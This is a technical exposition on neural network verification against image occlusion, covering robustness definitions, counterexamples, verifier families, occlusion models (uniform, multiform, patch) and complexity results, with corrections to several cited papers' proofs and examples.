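# Counterexamples from verifying neural networks against occlusion

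## Background: what a verifier proves and what it returns when the proof fails

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a neural network behaves on every input in a chosen set, including inputs that nobody has tried. An occlusion check uses verification to determine whether an image classifier keeps its answer whenever something covers a small part of the picture. When the classifier fails the check, some verification programs ("verifiers") return a counterexample, which is a specific occlusion, with its position, size and pixel values, that changes the answer.

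*OccRob* (Guo, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) gives two counterexamples on traffic signs. In the first, altering a square of 5 × 5 pixels on a 70 km/h speed limit sign makes the network classify it as 30 km/h. Each of the 25 pixels is changed separately and only by a limited amount. On another sign, photographed in different light, a 3 × 3 square of a single colour produces the same wrong label. The paper's program, also called OccRob, searches for such squares and can also prove that an image has none.

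### From pixels to a label

A network receives an image as a list of numbers. A grey image of 28 × 28 pixels becomes 784 numbers, each giving one pixel's brightness, often from 0 for black to 1 for white. A colour image needs three numbers per pixel.

A feed-forward network passes this list through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by a table of weights W and adds constants b. Every layer except the last then applies a simple function, the activation, to each result. If x is the image and z⁽⁰⁾ = x, then layer i computes

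z⁽ⁱ⁾ = ReLU(W⁽ⁱ⁾ z⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ⁱ⁾)

where ReLU, the "rectified linear unit", is a very common activation: ReLU(t) = max(0, t). It passes positive numbers through unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Training sets the weights and constants, and a verifier takes them as fixed.

The last layer outputs one score for each possible label, and the network's label for the image is the one with the highest score. How safely that label wins matters too. Suppose the original image gets label c. For any altered image x′, the score margin is

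margin(x′) = (score of c at x′) − (highest score of any other label at x′).

The label stays c while the margin is positive and changes when it is negative. Papers differ on how to treat a margin of exactly zero, which is a tie. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) counts a tie as a failure, while *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) counts a failure only when another label is strictly ahead.

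### Local robustness and its negation

Let Ω be the set of altered versions of x that the check allows. The network is locally robust at x if

for all x′ in Ω, label(x′) = label(x).

What the verifier proves depends on Ω, which a person has to choose. Most verification research considers faint noise over the whole image, so Ω contains every picture in which no pixel differs from the original by more than some small ε. For an occlusion check, Ω contains pictures that differ from the original only inside one small window.

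This definition is weaker than the word "robust" suggests. It covers only one image, so another photograph of the same sign needs its own check. It also requires the network's label to stay the same but not to be correct, so a network that labels a 70 sign as 30, with or without any allowed occlusion, is locally robust at that image. Zhou and colleagues avoid this by comparing the network's output with the correct label.

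Now negate the statement. "For all x′ in Ω the label stays the same" is false exactly when

there is an x′ in Ω with label(x′) ≠ label(x).

That x′ is the counterexample, and a single one disproves robustness. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) explains that verifiers in practice work on this second form. This is why their output can seem reversed to a newcomer. "SAT" (satisfiable) means a counterexample exists, and "UNSAT" (unsatisfiable) means the network is robust.

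### Testing, attacks and proof

A test runs the network on one altered image at a time. If Ω is small and finite, testing can cover all of it. For example, a black 5 × 5 square fits inside a 28 × 28 image at 576 whole-pixel positions, and a computer can try them all. But if each of the 25 covered pixels can take ten values, there are 10²⁵ patterns for every position, which is too many to test. If the values can vary continuously, there are infinitely many patterns.

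An attack is a more directed search for counterexamples. The usual one, projected gradient descent (PGD), computes how to change each pixel to lower the margin, takes a small step in that direction, moves the image back into Ω if it has left, and repeats, often from many random starting points. A successful attack produces a real counterexample, but a failed one doesn't prove that none exists, because the search may have missed it.

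An attack can fail to find a misclassification that exists. Tjeng and colleagues compared the PGD attack with their verifier on handwritten digits, using whole-image noise. For a network trained to withstand noise of up to 0.1 per pixel, PGD found misclassified versions of 4.11% of the test images. The verifier found them for 4.38% and proved the rest robust. For a network trained to withstand noise of up to 0.4, the figures were 39.22% and 48.98%, so PGD missed about a fifth of the images on which the network could fail.

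Attacks can be made to fail far more badly than that. Zhou and colleagues trained 26 small networks to misclassify particular points while resisting attack everywhere else. This produced 206 planted counterexamples that neither PGD, with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, nor a second suite of attacks could find. In the two networks where they measured it, the planted points lay extremely close to the boundary between labels, which helps explain why the attacks missed them. But these are artificial networks trained on synthetic data, so they provide little evidence of how often attacks miss counterexamples this badly in ordinary classifiers.

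*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the field's annual contest. One entry, SuperSimple, is deliberately minimal. It runs a PGD attack, makes one fairly quick attempt at a proof, and stops. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as the winning tool's 1,182, but completed only 544 proofs against the winner's 1,982. So somebody who only wants counterexamples can get most of them from an attack, and the more elaborate methods are useful for proofs and for the counterexamples an attack misses. The contest's tasks range from noisy images to aircraft collision avoidance, and the proportion may well be different for occlusions.

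### Sound, complete, or out of time

A verifier is sound if it never declares a network robust when it is not. It is complete if, given enough time, it always returns a proof or a counterexample.

A program that answers "unknown" to everything is sound, so the difficulty is to be sound and still prove something. SobolBox, another entry in the 2026 contest, estimates the range of a network's outputs from samples and reports "UNSAT" if no violation falls within that range. Its developer describes such answers as high-confidence but unsound, because the true range may be wider than the estimate.

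A verifier whose method is sound in theory can still give false proofs because of errors in its code. Zhou and colleagues planted their counterexamples to detect such failures. Two leading verifiers, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, reported that networks were robust at images where a counterexample was known to exist. Both relied on a shared software library that mishandled one type of layer, and its developers have since fixed the error. The 2023 version of Marabou, the verifier that OccRob uses as its engine, also gave false proofs, though none on fully connected ReLU networks, the type that OccRob checks. The cause remained unknown, but Marabou's developers suspected its interaction with an outside optimisation program. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) warns of a related problem, that when a method relies on a sophisticated general solver, the solver's internal shortcuts may break the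 guarantee.

A verifier can therefore end in three ways. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) represents them as 1 for a proof of robustness, −1 for a counterexample, and 0 for no conclusion. An incomplete verifier returns 0 when its reasoning is too coarse to decide. A complete verifier should never return 0, but in practice every run has a time limit (60 seconds per query in OccRob's experiments). If it hits the limit, it also ends without a conclusion, though unlike an incomplete verifier it could reach one with more time.

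Time limits are a serious constraint even for the best tools. Ladner and colleagues report a trial in which α,β-CROWN, the contest's winner, had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 tasks. Each task was to verify one of six image classifiers against whole-image noise, and all six had been trained with methods meant to make such proofs possible. α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 2,994 tasks, about 5%, including 14% of the tasks for one classifier.

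When a verifier returns no answer, even after a serious search, that is poor evidence that no counterexample exists. Every case with a planted counterexample contained a failure, yet with a limit of 100 seconds the verifiers mostly returned neither a proof nor a counterexample.

### Why a ReLU forces case splits

Verification is hard because the ReLU bends at zero. On either side of the bend, the function is a straight line. If every ReLU's input stayed on a known side, the whole network would reduce to one linear formula, and linear problems are comparatively easy.

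For example, suppose a toy network takes a single pixel p as input. The pixel's original value is 0.5, and an occlusion may change it to any value from 0 to 1. The network has two ReLUs, h₁ = ReLU(p − 0.5) and h₂ = ReLU(0.5 − p). Label A always scores 0.6, and label B scores h₁ + h₂. At p = 0.5, label B scores 0, so the network outputs label A.

Can any occlusion change it? Each ReLU can reach 0.5, so a crude estimate lets B score as much as 1 and puts the lowest possible margin at 0.6 − 1 = −0.4. No value of p actually produces that margin, since the two ReLUs are never positive together. To see this, a verifier has to split:

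- If p ≥ 0.5, then h₂ = 0 and B scores p − 0.5, which is at most 0.5.
- If p < 0.5, then h₁ = 0 and B scores 0.5 − p, which is again at most 0.5.

The margin is at least 0.1 in both cases, so together they prove robustness. If A's fixed score were 0.4, the first case would yield a counterexample at p = 1, where B scores 0.5.

Each ReLU whose input could be either positive or negative can double the number of cases. Most ReLUs in a real network don't need this split, because when the network's input can only vary within Ω, a verifier can often show that a ReLU's input stays positive throughout or stays negative. Such a ReLU is called "stable". Tjeng and colleagues examined two networks of the same design, each with 4,804 ReLUs, under noise of up to 0.1. In one, an average of 121 ReLUs per image remained undecided and verification took 3.5 seconds, while in the other, which was trained differently,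 the average was 546 and verification took 136 seconds. Even 121 undecided ReLUs allow more than 10³⁶ combinations, so a verifier is practical only if it can rule out nearly all of them without checking them one by one.

### Three families of verifier

The oldest of the three approaches uses SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers, which are programs that decide whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold at once. Here the conditions are that x′ is in Ω, that the scores are the network's output for x′, and that some other label gets the highest score. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz and colleagues presented a solver that handles ReLUs directly and tested it on networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains that the method delays splitting and often never needs to split a given ReLU. Marabou and OccRob also belong to this family.

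Mixed-integer programming treats the same conditions as an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each undecided ReLU gets a variable that is 0 when the unit outputs zero and 1 when it passes its input through. General-purpose optimisation software then solves the problem. Tjeng and colleagues prepared the problem first, mostly by settling as many ReLUs as possible, and found the smallest label-changing disturbances 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex. They also verified networks with over 100,000 ReLUs.

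Verifiers in the third family start by computing a lower bound on the margin. They use bound propagation, which pushes the range of possible pixel values through the network layer by layer. If the bound is positive, the proof is done; otherwise the verifier splits the problem in two, typically by fixing one ReLU as active in one half and inactive in the other, and computes tighter bounds for both halves. This loop is called branch and bound. In the version that De Palma and colleagues describe, the verifier also looks for a counterexample each time it takes up a subproblem, and stops as soon as it finds one. Bound propagation alone is sound but incomplete, and splitting makes it complete.

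This third approach currently leads. According to Ladner and colleagues, the best tools in the 2026 contest ran bound propagation on graphics processors inside a branch-and-bound search. The families overlap, however. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) treats modern SMT-based verifiers as a form of branch and bound, since they also divide the problem into cases and discard those that cannot contain a counterexample.

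## What counts as an occlusion

Every verifier needs an exact definition of the set Ω of allowed images. For an occlusion, where something covers part of the picture, the definition must specify the covered region's shape, size and possible positions, and the values its pixels may take. The region is called the window, and the rule for its new pixel values is called the colouring.

Researchers were occluding images before they tried to prove anything about the results. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes how Zeiler and Fergus (2013) moved a grey square across an image in fixed steps and recorded how much the network's activations changed at each position, which produced a heat map of the regions that mattered most to the classification. A 2014 variant filled the square with random pixel values instead of grey. Both are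 occlusions, but they produce quite different sets of images, so a network could classify an image correctly wherever the grey square is placed and still misclassify it when the square contains random pixels.

### The occlusion function

Guo and colleagues put all four choices into one formula, which OccRob applies to each pixel:

x′ᵢⱼ = xᵢⱼ − sᵢⱼ(xᵢⱼ − ζᵢⱼ)

Here xᵢⱼ is the original value of the pixel in row i and column j, and x′ᵢⱼ is its value after the occlusion. The choice of colour determines the colouring ζᵢⱼ (zeta), which is the value the pixel takes if the window covers it completely. The cover factor sᵢⱼ is the degree to which the window covers the pixel, from 0 to 1, and is determined by the window's shape, size and position.

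If a pixel has brightness 0.8 and the covering colour is 0.2, the pixel stays at 0.8 when s = 0 and becomes 0.2 when s = 1. When s = 0.5, it becomes 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5, halfway between the two. Fractional values of s arise only when the edge of the window lies between pixels, which OccRob allows. If windows have to line up with the pixel grid, s is a table of zeros with a block of ones.

The formula can also be written x′ = (1 − s)x + sζ. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which presents a defence against hostile stickers, uses the same form for the altered image, x′ = r ⊙ z + (1 − r) ⊙ x. Here ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel, r is 1 inside the sticker and 0 outside, and z is whatever the attacker prints on it. This is OccRob's function with s restricted to 0 and 1. Research on stickers and research on occlusion can therefore use the same formula but allow different values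 of ζ.

### Uniform, multiform and patch

In a uniform occlusion, every covered pixel takes the same value μ, so ζᵢⱼ = μ throughout the window. The value may be fixed in advance, for example to black, or the verifier may have to check a range of greys. The 3 × 3 single-colour square that made OccRob's traffic-sign network misclassify a speed-limit sign was a uniform occlusion.

In a multiform occlusion, each covered pixel may change independently, by at most a bound ε from its original value. The colouring is ζᵢⱼ = xᵢⱼ + δᵢⱼ, with each δᵢⱼ between −ε and ε. Substituting this into the occlusion function gives x′ᵢⱼ = xᵢⱼ + sᵢⱼδᵢⱼ, so the occlusion adds to the original pixel value instead of replacing it.

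Each pixel covered by a patch may take any valid value. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, allow any brightness from 0 to 1 inside a square of prescribed size. They do so because people who tamper with real objects usually use stickers or paint, which affect only a small part of the picture but can carry any design. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, define a patch in the same way and distinguish it from few-pixel changes, where the altered pixels may be scattered over the image.

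The occlusions in this research are small. Lyu and colleagues tested patches covering 0.4% and 2.4% of the pixels in each image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32 × 32 colour photographs. These patches correspond to squares of about 2 × 2 and 5 × 5 pixels.

Terminology varies between papers, most of all for "non-uniform". *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (Goyal and Dutta, 2026) first introduces non-uniform occlusion as a change bounded by ε, which is roughly the multiform case, although its formula bounds the new pixel value rather than the change. In the formal problem statement a page or so later, a non-uniform occlusion may give each pixel any value from 0 to 255, which makes it a patch. *VeNuS* (2022) computes "maximally non-uniform robust neighborhoods", where "non-uniform" describes a set of images on which the network is robust,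 not the colour of an occlusion. To interpret a result about "non-uniform" robustness, one therefore has to check which values a pixel may take.

### Hard cases

A multiform occlusion with a small ε doesn't hide anything. Suppose ε = 0.05, about 13 steps on the usual scale of 256 grey levels, and the window lies across an edge between a dark area at 0.2 and a light one at 0.8. After the worst permitted change, the dark side is at most 0.25 and the light side at least 0.75, so a person would still see the edge easily. This is noise confined to a small square, which people wouldn't ordinarily call an occlusion.

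As ε grows, the occlusion allowed by this definition gradually becomes an arbitrary patch. A mid-grey pixel can take any valid value once ε reaches 0.5, while a black or white pixel needs ε = 1. So "robust to multiform occlusion" could mean anything from resistance to faint local noise to resistance to arbitrary stickers, depending on the value of ε, which a summary may well leave out.

With small ε, multiform occlusion is also a special case of the whole-image noise studied in most verification research. Whole-image noise lets every pixel change by up to ε, which includes the case where only 25 of them change. A proof against whole-image noise therefore covers every multiform occlusion with the same ε, and a multiform counterexample is also a counterexample for whole-image noise.

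A verifier could in principle handle black squares the same way, by allowing enough whole-image noise to include them, but the resulting check would be useless. An L∞ ball of radius ε is the set of images in which no pixel differs from the original by more than ε. To contain a black square placed over pixels of brightness 0.8, the ball needs a radius of 0.8, which allows every other pixel to change by 0.8 as well.

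Even a radius of 0.5 is too large. Any pixel value between 0 and 1 is within 0.5 of mid-grey, so a ball of radius 0.5 around any image contains the blank grey image. A network that was robust at that radius on both a picture of a cat and a picture of a lorry would have to label the blank image both "cat" and "lorry", which no classifier can do. We therefore can't learn anything about black squares from a failed check at such a radius.

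Measuring the total change instead of the largest one is a little better, but it has the same defect. Turning a white 5 × 5 square black moves the image by a Euclidean distance of 5 (the square root of the sum of 25 squared changes of 1). On a 28 × 28 image, changing every pixel by about 0.18 moves it the same distance. An occlusion must be confined to one window, and a norm ball can't impose that restriction.

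Robustness to 5 × 5 multiform occlusions implies robustness to 3 × 3 ones, because a multiform occlusion can change a pixel by zero. A 5 × 5 occlusion that leaves its outer ring unchanged is a 3 × 3 occlusion. The same is true of patches, since the attacker may "repaint" a pixel in its original colour. Chiang and colleagues point out that a guarantee against square patches therefore also holds for any other shape that fits inside the square.

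For uniform occlusions, robustness to 5 × 5 squares doesn't imply robustness to smaller ones. A black 5 × 5 square blackens its outer ring, so it can't produce the same image as a black 3 × 3 square inside it unless that ring was already black. For example, a network that has learned to respond to a dark spot surrounded by white might respond to a black 3 × 3 square on a white area, but not to a 5 × 5 square that fills the whole area and leaves no white around it. A claim of robustness to uniform squares "up to 5 × 5" therefore requires checking every size from 1 × 1 to 5 × 5. On a 28 × 28 image, that means checking 3,390 windows instead of 576, or 16,900 if rectangles are allowed too.

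With the same windows, patches include every uniform and every multiform occlusion, so a proof of robustness against patches covers both. Uniform and multiform occlusions generally don't include each other, so a network can pass either check and fail the other. A uniform black square over a bright area changes pixels by more than any small ε, and a multiform pattern usually has more than one colour.

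### How many occlusions are there?

An n × n square fits into an m × m image at (m − n + 1)² whole-pixel positions. For a 5 × 5 square on a 28 × 28 image, this is 24² = 576. Nearly all of the problem's growth therefore comes from the colouring rather than the position.

| Colouring of a 5 × 5 window | Cases on a 28 × 28 grey image | Does the check also cover smaller windows? |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, one fixed grey | 576 | No |
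| Uniform, any of 256 greys | 147,456 | No |
| Multiform, ε = 0.1 | up to about 10⁴⁵ | Yes |
| Patch, 256 greys per pixel | about 10⁶³ | Yes |

The table counts combinations of window and colouring, a few of which produce the same image. The last row is 576 × 256²⁵.

The occlusions in the first row can be checked without a verifier, because there are few enough to try them all. *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* (Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues, 2019) presents a verification method for changes such as rotation and hue shifts, but checks occlusion by running the network on every occluded image. It describes a square occlusion by three whole numbers, two for its position and one for its side length. In a 28 × 28 image, 7,714 such squares lie wholly inside the frame.

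They did this for eight networks, using 200 randomly chosen test images, and reported the average side length up to which a network kept its label. On MNIST, a standard set of 28 × 28 images of handwritten digits, the averages for four networks ranged from about 10.6 to 11.6 pixels. On CIFAR-10 they were about 3.3 for all three networks, and on German traffic signs 2.7 for the only network tested. Run times ranged from 0.14 to 1.28 seconds.

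The gap between digits and photographs is large. A square of side 11 covers 15% of an MNIST image, and one of side 3 covers less than 1% of a CIFAR-10 image. Some of this gap may be an artefact of the square's colour, which the paper does not state. MNIST digits are white on a mostly black background, so a black square would have changed nothing in many positions.

Exhaustive testing of a finite set like this one is both sound and complete, but it must cover every member of the set. *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (2019) describes an attack that also slides a grey rectangle over the image, but with a stride, which means it skips positions to save time. The stride was 5 pixels for face recognition, which tests about one position in 25, and 2 pixels for traffic signs, which tests about one in four. The attack then kept the position where grey did the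 most damage and looked for harmful noise only inside that rectangle. This is a reasonable way to find failures, but finding none doesn't rule them out, because there could be one at an untested position or at a position where grey is harmless but another pattern isn't.

The second row of the table is feasible too. If Mohapatra and colleagues' times are per image, their computer checked roughly 10,000 squares a second on MNIST, so 147,456 cases would take about 15 seconds. Colour images are harder because a square can be any of 256³, or nearly 17 million, colours. A 5 × 5 square on a 32 × 32 colour image has 784 possible positions, which makes about 13 billion cases. Mohapatra and colleagues warn that combining perturbations also multiplies the count. Two separate 5 × 5 squares on the grey image, each with its own grey level, give about 10¹⁰ cases.

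Testing every case is impossible when a parameter is continuous. Mohapatra and colleagues illustrate this with rotation. Someone who tests a million angles between 0° and 90° might find no failure at 30° or at the next angle, 30.00009°, but miss one in between. The same applies to a grey level that can be any real number and to a window that can move by fractions of a pixel. Cameras record only 256 levels, so for a uniform grey square at whole-pixel positions, treating the grey level as continuous seems to be just a mathematical convenience, which is an argument for testing over verification. Multiform occlusions and patches remain impractical to enumerate even with 256 levels, because 10⁴⁵ cases are too many to test.

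Even when an occlusion's colour can take any real value, testing a few colours is sometimes enough. Goyal and Dutta study binarized networks, in which every hidden unit outputs +1 or −1 according to the sign of its input. With the window held in place, the input to each first-layer unit is m·c + q, where c is the colour of the occlusion and m and q are constants. The unit's output can flip only at c = −q/m. Between two neighbouring flips, the first layer's outputs don't change, so the later layers and the label don't change either. In their small example, two units receive 2c + 2 and 2c + 3, which change sign at c = −1 and c = −1.5, so testing three colours is enough to cover every real c.

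The general procedure tests each flip point plus one colour below the lowest. If m is negative, the unit flips just after the flip point, and the procedure can miss the colours beyond it. A small correction is to also test one colour inside every interval, which brings the total to at most 2N + 1 colours per position for N first-layer units.

This shortcut doesn't work for ReLU networks, because their scores keep changing between the bends. A label can therefore change where no first-layer unit switches, and later layers add more bends. These networks need a verifier once the colour or the position is continuous. The problem is harder when each covered pixel varies separately, because there are then 25 unknowns instead of one. For patches, Chiang and colleagues divided the work by listing the positions one by one and using bounds only for the pixel values, which is sensible given how few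 positions there are.

### The property and its counterexample

Local occlusion robustness is local robustness where Ω is the set of all images that the occlusion function can produce from x with an allowed window (its shape, size and position) and an allowed colouring. A claim that a network is "robust to occlusion" is incomplete unless it specifies the allowed windows and colourings, because two networks with the same "occlusion robustness" score may have passed very different checks.

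A counterexample consists of one allowed window and one allowed colouring for which the label changes. To report it in full, a verifier has to give:

- the original image and the network's label for it;
- the window's size and position, including any fraction of a pixel;
- the colouring, which is a single value for a uniform occlusion on a grey image and a separate value for each covered pixel otherwise;
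- the resulting image x′ and its new label.

Some of this is redundant, since x′ can be computed from the original image, the window and the colouring. Recovering the window and colouring from x′ is harder. If a covered pixel keeps its original value, several windows may be compatible with x′, and if windows can have fractional positions, a faint grey pixel could be lightly covered by a dark colour or fully covered by a grey one. An altered image without its window and colouring may therefore show that the label changed, but not whether the occlusion was allowed.

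The definition does not require that the label still be recognizable. A black square over the digit that distinguishes a 30 sign from an 80 sign counts as an occlusion, even though a person could only guess which sign it was.

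## Why a counterexample is easy to check and can be hard to find

Checking a proposed occlusion takes very little work. Given the window and its pixel values, a computer builds the altered image, runs the network on it once and compares the new label with the original. One network in OccRob's experiments has 784 inputs, three hidden layers of 200 units and 10 outputs, so a run takes 784 × 200 + 200 × 200 + 200 × 200 + 200 × 10 = 238,800 multiplications. A modern processor does these in less than a millisecond. Finding an occlusion that changes the label can be far harder, and complexity theory can be used to work out when it is.

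### NP and its complement

A yes-or-no question is in the class NP if every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. "Short" and "quickly" mean that the certificate's length and the checking time grow at most polynomially with the problem's size n, like n² or n³ but not 2ⁿ. The question "Does some allowed occlusion change the label?" is in NP, with the occlusion itself as the certificate.

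The question "Is the network robust at this image?" reverses the answers to "Is there a counterexample?" A "yes" now means that every allowed occlusion leaves the label unchanged, which no single occlusion can prove. Questions whose "no" answers have short certificates form the class coNP, which most researchers believe differs from NP. If they do differ, then wherever the search for counterexamples is at least as hard as every problem in NP, some robust networks have no short proof of robustness. The distinction matters less for running time, because a program that answers one question quickly also answers the other once its output is flipped.

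Papers on occlusion tend to confuse the question of whether a network is robust with the question of whether a counterexample exists. Guo and colleagues claim that determining whether a network is robust to occlusion is NP-complete, meaning that the problem is in NP and at least as hard as every other problem in NP. To show that it is in NP, they pick one occlusion and check that the network gives the same label with and without it. But agreement only shows that this one occlusion is harmless. The argument works if they check that the labels differ instead, but it then applies to deciding whether a counterexample exists. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, separate the two questions. For ReLU networks, deciding whether some input has a property is NP-complete, and deciding whether all inputs have it is coNP-complete.

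The certificate also has to be short. Twenty-five grey pixels with 256 possible levels each need only 25 bytes. But verifiers usually allow any real pixel value in a range, and a real number can have infinitely many digits. According to Sälzer and Lange, the NP-completeness proof in the Reluplex paper does not account for this. They repair the proof by first choosing, for each ReLU, whether it outputs zero or passes its input through. These choices reduce the network to a single linear formula, so finding an input becomes a linear program. If a linear program with rational coefficients has an optimal solution, it has one with polynomially many digits, so whenever a counterexample exists, a short one does too.

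This repair works for occlusions at whole-pixel positions, and at fractional positions if the colour is fixed. When a fractional position and the colour both vary, the occlusion function multiplies two unknowns, the cover factor and the colour, so the conditions are no longer linear and proving membership in NP needs a different argument.

### The gap in OccRob's hardness proof

To prove that a new problem is hard, one shows how to turn every instance of a known hard problem into an instance of the new one, so that a fast method for the new problem would also solve the old one. Guo and colleagues argue in the opposite direction. They express the occlusion check as an instance of reachability, the problem of deciding whether some input that meets given linear conditions produces an output that meets others. Since reachability is NP-complete for ReLU networks, they conclude that the occlusion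 check is too.

Hard problems can have easy special cases. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) gives one for reachability: if every unit outputs its input, the problem reduces to linear programming, which has polynomial-time algorithms. Sälzer and Lange give another. If the number of ReLUs can't exceed some constant k, there are at most 2ᵏ combinations of active and inactive ReLUs, so an algorithm can solve a linear program for each.

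In the instances used in OccRob's proof, the window's size and colour are constants and only its position varies. If the window has to line up with the pixel grid, there are no more positions than pixels, and running the network at every position solves the problem in polynomial time. The claim of NP-completeness is therefore false for whole-pixel positions unless P = NP, meaning that every problem in NP has a polynomial-time algorithm. OccRob also allows infinitely many positions between pixels, so this counting argument doesn't settle the version that its proof addresses.

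### Free pixel values

Hardness is easy to establish when the window covers the whole image and each pixel may take any value from 0 to 1. The question is then whether any image gets a different label. Sälzer and Lange prove that the corresponding reachability problem is NP-hard even for a network with one hidden layer and one output. They start from 3-SAT, the standard NP-complete problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for a set of variables satisfies every clause in a list. Each clause, such as "p, or q, or not r", is satisfied when at least one of its three conditions holds.

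Their construction needs only small changes to become an occlusion check. Give the image one pixel per variable, with white (1) for true and black (0) for false. For n variables, let label A always score n/2 − ½, and let label B score

Σ |xᵢ − ½| − Σ ReLU(1 − t).

The first sum runs over the pixels and the second over the clauses. For each clause, t is the sum of its three terms, counting x for a plain variable and 1 − x for a negated one. Since |x − ½| = ReLU(x − ½) + ReLU(½ − x), one hidden layer is enough. The original image is uniformly mid-grey, for which B scores 0 and the network outputs A.

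The first sum reaches its maximum of n/2 only when every pixel is pure black or pure white. A clause with three false terms then lowers B's score by one, and a satisfied clause leaves it unchanged. If some assignment satisfies every clause, its image gives B a score of n/2 and changes the label. If no assignment does, B's score never exceeds n/2 − 1, even with grey pixels. Moving pixels towards grey can reduce a clause's penalty, but it lowers the first sum by at least as much.

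For example, take three pixels p, q and r and the clauses "p or q or r" and "not p or q or not r". Label A scores 1. An all-black image violates the first clause, so label B scores 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. Turning q white satisfies both clauses and raises B's score to 1.5, which makes this image a counterexample. With three pixels, anyone can find it by trial and error, but a method that found such images quickly for every network would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

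The problem stays hard even when each pixel is restricted to a narrow range. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that, for a network with one hidden layer and one output, checking an upper limit on that output is coNP-hard over any region of inputs that contains an open set. A multiform occlusion of the whole image allows such a region, however small ε is.

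These proofs require the number of free pixels to grow, so they don't apply to a 5 × 5 window on a grey image, which has 25 free values whatever the size of the image. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) analyses an algorithm that lists every region of inputs in which the network is linear and solves a linear program in each one. With d free inputs and h hidden layers of at most n units, the number of regions grows no faster than n^(hd). This is polynomial in n when d and h are constant, so a 5 × 5 patch on a network with a fixed number of layers is formally an easy case.

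Finding a counterexample is not easy in practice. For the network at the start of this section, n^(hd) is 200⁷⁵, or about 10¹⁷². Froese and colleagues also show that the exponent must grow in proportion to d in the worst case if the Exponential Time Hypothesis (a widely used assumption that 3-SAT takes exponential time) holds. A verifier can still succeed on a particular image, because most of those regions may lie outside Ω or be easy to rule out in large groups.

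### One shared colour in a network of signs

In binarized networks, whose hidden units output +1 or −1, the difficulty of finding a counterexample depends on how the covered pixels may be coloured. Goyal and Dutta prove that the search is NP-complete when each covered pixel may take any value from 0 to 255, but takes polynomial time when all covered pixels share one colour c.

Their hardness proof also uses a window over the whole image. The first layer turns each pixel into +1 or −1 depending on whether its value is at least 127.5, and the remaining layers evaluate a logical formula on the results. The proof of membership in NP has a small error, because its certificate is a list of +1s and −1s, which is not an occlusion and doesn't show that the image lies in Ω. A certificate that gives the window's position and its pixel values as whole numbers corrects this.

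For a shared colour, recall that a first-layer unit's input is m·c + q while the window stays in place, so the unit switches at most once, at c = −q/m. If the unit has weights wᵢ and constant b, then

m = Σ wᵢ over the covered pixels and q = b + Σ wᵢxᵢ over the uncovered ones.

Later layers depend only on the first layer's signs, so testing the switching points and one colour inside each interval is enough, however deep the network is.

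The published procedure tests fewer colours and can miss an interval when m is negative. For example, a unit with input −c − 1 outputs +1 both at its switching point, c = −1, and at the extra test colour just below it, c = −1.1. If this is the only first-layer unit, the procedure never tests the network on a colour above −1.

Goyal and Dutta illustrate the algorithm with an image of six pixels, in three rows of two: 2 and 3, 13 and 14, 15 and 16. A 2 × 2 window covers the last four. The two first-layer units have weights (1, −1, −1, 1, 1, 1) and (−1, 1, −1, 1, 1, 1), with constants 3 and 2. Their inputs are

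2 − 3 + 2c + 3 = 2c + 2

−2 + 3 + 2c + 2 = 2c + 3

and they switch at c = −1 and c = −1.5. The table printed with the example contains arithmetic errors, including the wrong class for colours below −1.5. The correct values are:

| | c < −1.5 | −1.5 ≤ c < −1 | c ≥ −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | −1, −1 | −1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Second hidden layer | −1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, −1 |
| Third hidden layer | 1, −1 | 1, 1 | 1, −1 |
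| Scores of the four classes | 0, −2, 2, 0 | 2, 0, 0, −2 | 0, −2, 2, 0 |
| Label | class 3 | class 1 | class 3 |

On the original image, the first-layer inputs are 34 and 35. Both are positive, so the later layers behave as in the last column and the label is class 3. If c may be any real number, c = −1.5 is a counterexample.

But a pixel can't have a brightness of −1.5, because valid values run from 0 to 255, and the label stays at class 3 over that whole range. In the window's only other position, over the first four pixels, the covered weights of each unit add up to zero, so the colour has no effect and the label is again class 3. The network is therefore robust to every valid 2 × 2 uniform occlusion of this image, even though the algorithm as published returns "non-robust". The algorithm should discard switching points outside the valid range. In this example that leaves a single interval,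 so one run per position proves robustness.

The algorithm's total time depends on how many runs it makes and how long each one takes. Goyal and Dutta give the time for a run as the product of the layer sizes. For hidden layers of equal width, that product grows exponentially with depth, so it wouldn't support their claim of polynomial time. A run actually takes N₁N₂ + N₂N₃ + … multiplications, because each layer does its multiplications once and passes on the results. With this sum in place of the product, their claim holds. For a binarized network of the same shape as the OccRob one above, the sum is 238,800, while the product of the input and hidden layer sizes is about 6.3 billion.

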